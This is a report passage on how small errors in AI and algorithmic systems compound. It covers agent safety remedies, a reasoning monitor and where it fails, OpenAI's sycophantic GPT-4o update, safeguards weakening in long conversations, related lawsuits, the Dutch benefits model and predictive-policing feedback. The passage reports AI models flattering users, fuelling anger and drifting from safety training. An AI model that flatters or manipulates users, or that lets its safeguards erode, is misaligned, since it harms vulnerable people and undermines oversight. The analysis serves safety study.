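Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for three of the losses they had found: extra safety training on 1,000 examples, a note telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and an instruction to avoid harmful answers when choosing among several.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
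| The model, through self-training | safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| The agent's memory | refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| The agent's workflow | refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The note about memories did not measurably reduce the agent's performance, as it still solved 60% of 50 programming tasks. None of the remedies restored the original level of safety, and Shao and colleagues applied each of them only after safety had declined. An agent that kept learning might lose the recovered safety again.

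Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by adding refusals of harmful requests to the agent's memory. This largely stopped the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks the agent had carried out. However, the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, so it had partly learned to refuse in general. Han and colleagues had more success in a bargaining game, where agents trained to stick to their assigned roles rarely broke them over six rounds. That training used examples from the same kind of game, so it may not protect against unfamiliar temptations.

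Das and colleagues instead built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and blocks its output if it finds an unresolved risk. In a test on one model, the monitor blocked 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures due to changed instructions or memories but only 55% of those due to changed tools, because a faulty tool can cause harm even when the agent's reasoning looks harmless.

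Blocking 71% of violations could be enough to stop a chain. If blocked outputs had no further effect, an m of 3 would fall to 0.87 and the chain would die out, but an m of 4 would fall only to 1.16 and the chain could continue. A blocked output may still affect later behaviour, though, if it stays in the agent's memory or other agents can see it. So a developer would probably also have to remove blocked outputs from everything the agents learn from.

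## Deployed systems in which small repeated errors became serious harm

In deployed systems, small errors have combined into harm that checks on individual steps missed. OpenAI merged several changes to ChatGPT that had each looked good individually, and released a model that flattered its users. In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring model selected parents for checks, and strict rules and suspicious officials could then leave them with debts of thousands of euros. The clearest account of how small errors grow out of control comes from predictive policing, but most of that evidence is mathematical or simulated.

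### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it was too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

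OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for the separate effects.

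An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a model would give an honest answer and a flattering one equally often without any reward. Training multiplies the odds of the honest answer by e^(10d), where d is the honest answer's reward minus the flattering answer's. This difference starts at 1, and three changes each reduce it by 0.4.

| Changes included | Lead of the honest answer | Share of flattering answers |
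|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| one | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| two | 0.2 | 12% |
| three | −0.2 | 88% |

A developer who tested each of the three changes separately would find that it adds about a quarter of a percentage point. Adding up these effects would give a predicted share of about 0.7%, but the actual share is 88%.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but not for sycophancy. Its automatic tests covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions on topics such as suicide and health. It then looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. This trial was poorly suited to finding the problem, because the update had trained the model on the same kind of approval. Some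 expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Comparing the new version with a fixed reference would not have helped either, unless the comparison had measured sycophancy. OpenAI saw the problem only after the release, during two days of monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and the next day began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. That reversed the change in the model, but not the effects of any bad advice users had already followed. OpenAI mentions mental health and emotional over-reliance as risks, but does not report how many people were harmed.

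OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and block a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, even when the user trial looked good. These measures address the missing test, but testing each change separately is still not enough. Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the developer has to test the one it intends to release.

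The case concerns a single update, so it is evidence that changes can combine within an update, but not that harm builds up from one update to the next.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

A model's parameters normally stay the same during a conversation, but the text it responds to gets longer with every message. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

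Long conversations would fail more often than short ones even at a constant risk per reply, but OpenAI says the risk can also rise as the conversation continues. Suppose the chance of an unsafe answer is 0.001% at the first reply, 0.002% at the second, and so on. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is then about 0.055% over ten replies and 18% over 200. A developer who measured the ten-reply rate and multiplied by 20 would expect only 1.1% over 200 replies.

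ChatGPT had automatic classifiers that checked single replies and blocked those that broke its safety rules, but OpenAI found that they sometimes let such replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was. A classifier that checks each reply separately can also miss a pattern that only becomes clear over many replies. OpenAI was in the best position to see such patterns because it could test whole conversations, while a user in distress may be least able to notice a gradual change.

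The company has since worked on both problems. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts for a model update, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. If an update cuts a constant risk per reply by 80%, a conversation can be five times as long before it carries the old total risk, but only about 2.2 times as long if the risk rises with every reply, as in the example.

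By February 2026, OpenAI was also testing its models on simulated long conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). Later that year, it tested giving the model summaries of safety-relevant context to help it recognise risks that emerge only over time. OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. This figure is relative, so we can't tell from it how many unsafe responses remain. A rise from 50% to 69.5% would be a 39% improvement, and so would a rise from 70% to 97.3%.

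### What the lawsuits allege

Many people have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT contributed to suicides or other harm. A California court has grouped such suits under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

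One of the plaintiffs is the father of a 15-year-old boy who died in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT, which the boy first used for schoolwork and photo captions, acted as a philosophy mentor, drew him into increasingly dark ideas, and did not end the conversation when he spoke of suicide. The father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Neither word is harmful, so if the account is right, a check that judged each reply separately could have passed much of the conversation.

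*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed separately against OpenAI on 14 October, following one by Florida in June. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without good grounds that its products were safe. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitation of human feelings to make users dependent.

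All of these are allegations. The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in December 2026, and the court had not decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the strict rules on defective products would not apply. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design. Earlier rulings on social media differ, according to the National Law Review. In 2023 one California court considered Facebook more like a service, while another examined the disputed functions one by one.

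OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but this does not show that they did so in any particular case or that the weakening led to a death. The company has asked people to reserve judgement, because first filings often leave out relevant facts. Complete chat records could show how the replies changed over time. It would be harder to establish what would have happened without those replies, because distress and isolation can cause heavy use as well as result from it.

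### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch government pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and may demand the money back if it later finds a claim incorrect. From about 2011 the benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, focused increasingly on fraud. It wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and sometimes demanded thousands of euros from them.

Between April 2013 and November 2019, the agency used a model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used dozens of indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1.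 Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had raised a score.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The agency removed it in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer improved the predictions. The data protection authority concluded that the indicator was unnecessary and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister for the agency's handling of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), and the technology news site Computable put the fine at €2.75 million.

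A high score from the model could delay a payment and lead an official to ask for evidence, but the model did not decide who received benefits. The greater damage came from the next step, in which the agency could reduce or stop the benefit if a parent sent no reply or an incomplete one. In some procedures it stopped the benefit when it sent a reminder, although the law required it to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed.

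During some periods, a large debt counted as a sign of bad faith, and any parent who owed more than a certain amount automatically received the label "intent or gross negligence". The agency could refuse parents with this label a personal repayment plan, which made their debts harder to repay. Of about 26,000 childcare applications that the model selected, roughly 3,100 led to this label.

Officials could also mark a person for special treatment, which sent every later application or change to a manual check. They had no clear instructions on when to do this. The agency has since deleted all such marks more than a year old, so that people no longer remain under suspicion indefinitely.

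### How much the Dutch model contributed

The benefits agency tried to separate the model's effect from that of its other checks in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which two outside professors reviewed. The study examined 600 childcare applications that the model had selected and 600 that officials had checked because the benefit was large.

| What happened | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
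|---|---|---|
| Agency asked for evidence | 448 | 499 |
| Parent sent no reply or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
| Agency then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Official marked the parent for special treatment | 233 | 186 |
| Agency asked a marked parent for new evidence | 7 | 0 |
| Parent objected or asked for a review | 67 | 81 |
| Agency accepted the objection or request | 46 | 51 |

Officials handled both groups similarly, and the agency found no sign that they were harsher when the model had selected the file. The agency had chosen 100 files in each group because the parents were recognised victims. Among the other 500 parents in each group, 146 in the first and 145 in the second were officially recognised as victims. These shares do not apply to all parents, because the agency sampled fixed numbers of files with different outcomes. But they suggest that once officials opened a file, it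 mattered little whether the model had chosen it. According to the study, the strict application of the law until the end of 2019, combined with institutional bias, could devastate families.

This comparison covers only parents the model had already selected, so it does not rule out discrimination in the selection itself. Suppose a selected parent has a 10% chance of a wrongful demand, whatever their nationality. If the model selects 4% of non-Dutch parents and 2% of Dutch parents, the overall risk is 0.4% for non-Dutch parents and 0.2% for Dutch parents. Non-Dutch parents would be twice as likely to be harmed even if officials treated every selected parent identically. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

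Harm seems to have grown mainly through the chain of decisions after a single selection, and less through the model selecting the same people again. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, so it cannot have selected most of them more than once. The marks for special treatment led to many further checks but few new requests for evidence, only seven among the 233 marked parents in the table.

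About 5,500 of the people the model selected are also recognised victims of the affair. In total, the affair harmed tens of thousands of parents and their families, because other checks also led to wrongful demands.

Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the cases the model selected. This may have helped to hide the problem, because it could easily have looked like proof that the model was finding incorrect claims. If the agency then used benefits stopped over missing documents as examples of incorrect applications, the model would have learned to select similar parents, much like a model that trains on its own output. We don't know how far this happened, and the agency says it can no longer reconstruct why the model selected particular applications.

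Parents could object to each decision, but only about 3,700 objections followed the 93,000 selections, a rate of 4%. In the sample of childcare applications chosen by the model, the agency accepted 69% of objections and requests for review. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so this is not the error rate for all decisions, but it should have been a warning. The agency had the records to see the total, and the National Ombudsman called its approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, but the agency kept using the model for another two years.

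### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

Some police forces have used algorithms to decide where to patrol. Officers record the crimes they find, and those records influence where the algorithm sends them next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can go wrong even if every recorded crime is real.

Coloured balls in an urn represent the records. Suppose a city has two areas, A and B, with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area of that colour, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. An area with more balls gets more patrols, so the police find more crimes there and add more balls.

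If patrols are equally likely to find a crime in either area, the share of patrols sent to A eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Two areas with the same amount of crime could end up with very different amounts of policing because of a few early finds.

If patrols find crime more often in A, the share of patrols sent there approaches 100%, however small the difference. The table shows how fast this happens, starting from ten balls of each colour and ignoring chance. The last row gives the share that would be proportional to the crime rates.

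| Patrols so far | Sent to A, if patrols find crime 20% of the time in A and 10% in B | Sent to A, if the rates are 11% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 69% |
| Proportional share | 67% | 52% |

In theory, a small difference in rates is enough to cause a runaway, but the process can be very slow. With rates of 11% and 10%, a city that sent out 100 patrols a day would need about 27 years for A's share of patrols to reach 69%. The distortion is considerable long before then. After 100 days, or 10,000 patrols, A gets 59% of patrols, though it has only 52% of the crime.

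The error is to treat the number of crimes found as a measure of crime, without allowing for how often the police looked. To correct it, Ensign and colleagues count only some of the crimes that patrols find. When the police find a crime in A, the corrected model adds a ball for A with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and vice versa.

Suppose A has 80% of the balls, and patrols find crime 20% of the time in A and 10% in B. Of 1,000 patrols, 800 go to A and find 160 crimes, of which the police count 20%, or 32. The other 200 go to B and find 20 crimes, of which they count 80%, or 16. These counts have the same two-to-one ratio as the crime rates, so the share of patrols sent to A settles at 67% in the long run instead of 100%.

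Residents' crime reports also weaken the feedback because they depend less on where the police patrol, but Ensign and colleagues found that reports alone do not eliminate the feedback. Their correction recovers only the rate at which patrols find crime, which can differ from the true crime rate if, for example, officers search people more readily in one area.

They confirmed the runaway and the correction in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing algorithm, using data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac had used the same kind of data in a 2016 simulation. The police records were real but the patrols were simulated, so these studies show what the algorithm would do under the researchers' assumptions about how patrols find crime.

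Field evidence is thinner and less alarming. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by human analysts. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Two of the three had co-founded PredPol, and the trial did not test for a feedback loop over many years. It also covered burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, so the feedback should have been weaker than for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

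### Cases chosen because they went wrong

We cannot use these cases to estimate how often small errors build up into serious harm. Suppose 1,000 organisations use learning systems whose errors could combine, and the errors cause serious harm in only ten. If regulators and journalists investigate just those ten, every published case will involve errors that built up into serious harm, although this did not happen in 99% of the systems.

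To estimate a rate, we would also need to count the systems and updates that caused no trouble. We can make a very rough estimate from OpenAI's account. By May 2025, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, apparently including the one it withdrew. Even if these five were a random sample of all such updates, the 95% confidence interval for the share that a company has to withdraw would run from about 0.5% to 72%. The four updates that OpenAI did not withdraw may also have caused harm.

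The cases also cannot test whether a per-step guarantee would have kept the total harm small, because none of the systems had one. ChatGPT had tests and classifiers, and Dutch parents could object to a decision, but nobody had proved a limit on how much harm one update, reply or decision could add. The cases do show that limiting the wrong quantity would have helped little. For instance, a strict cap on errors in police records would not have stopped the feedback in the urn model, where every record is correct.
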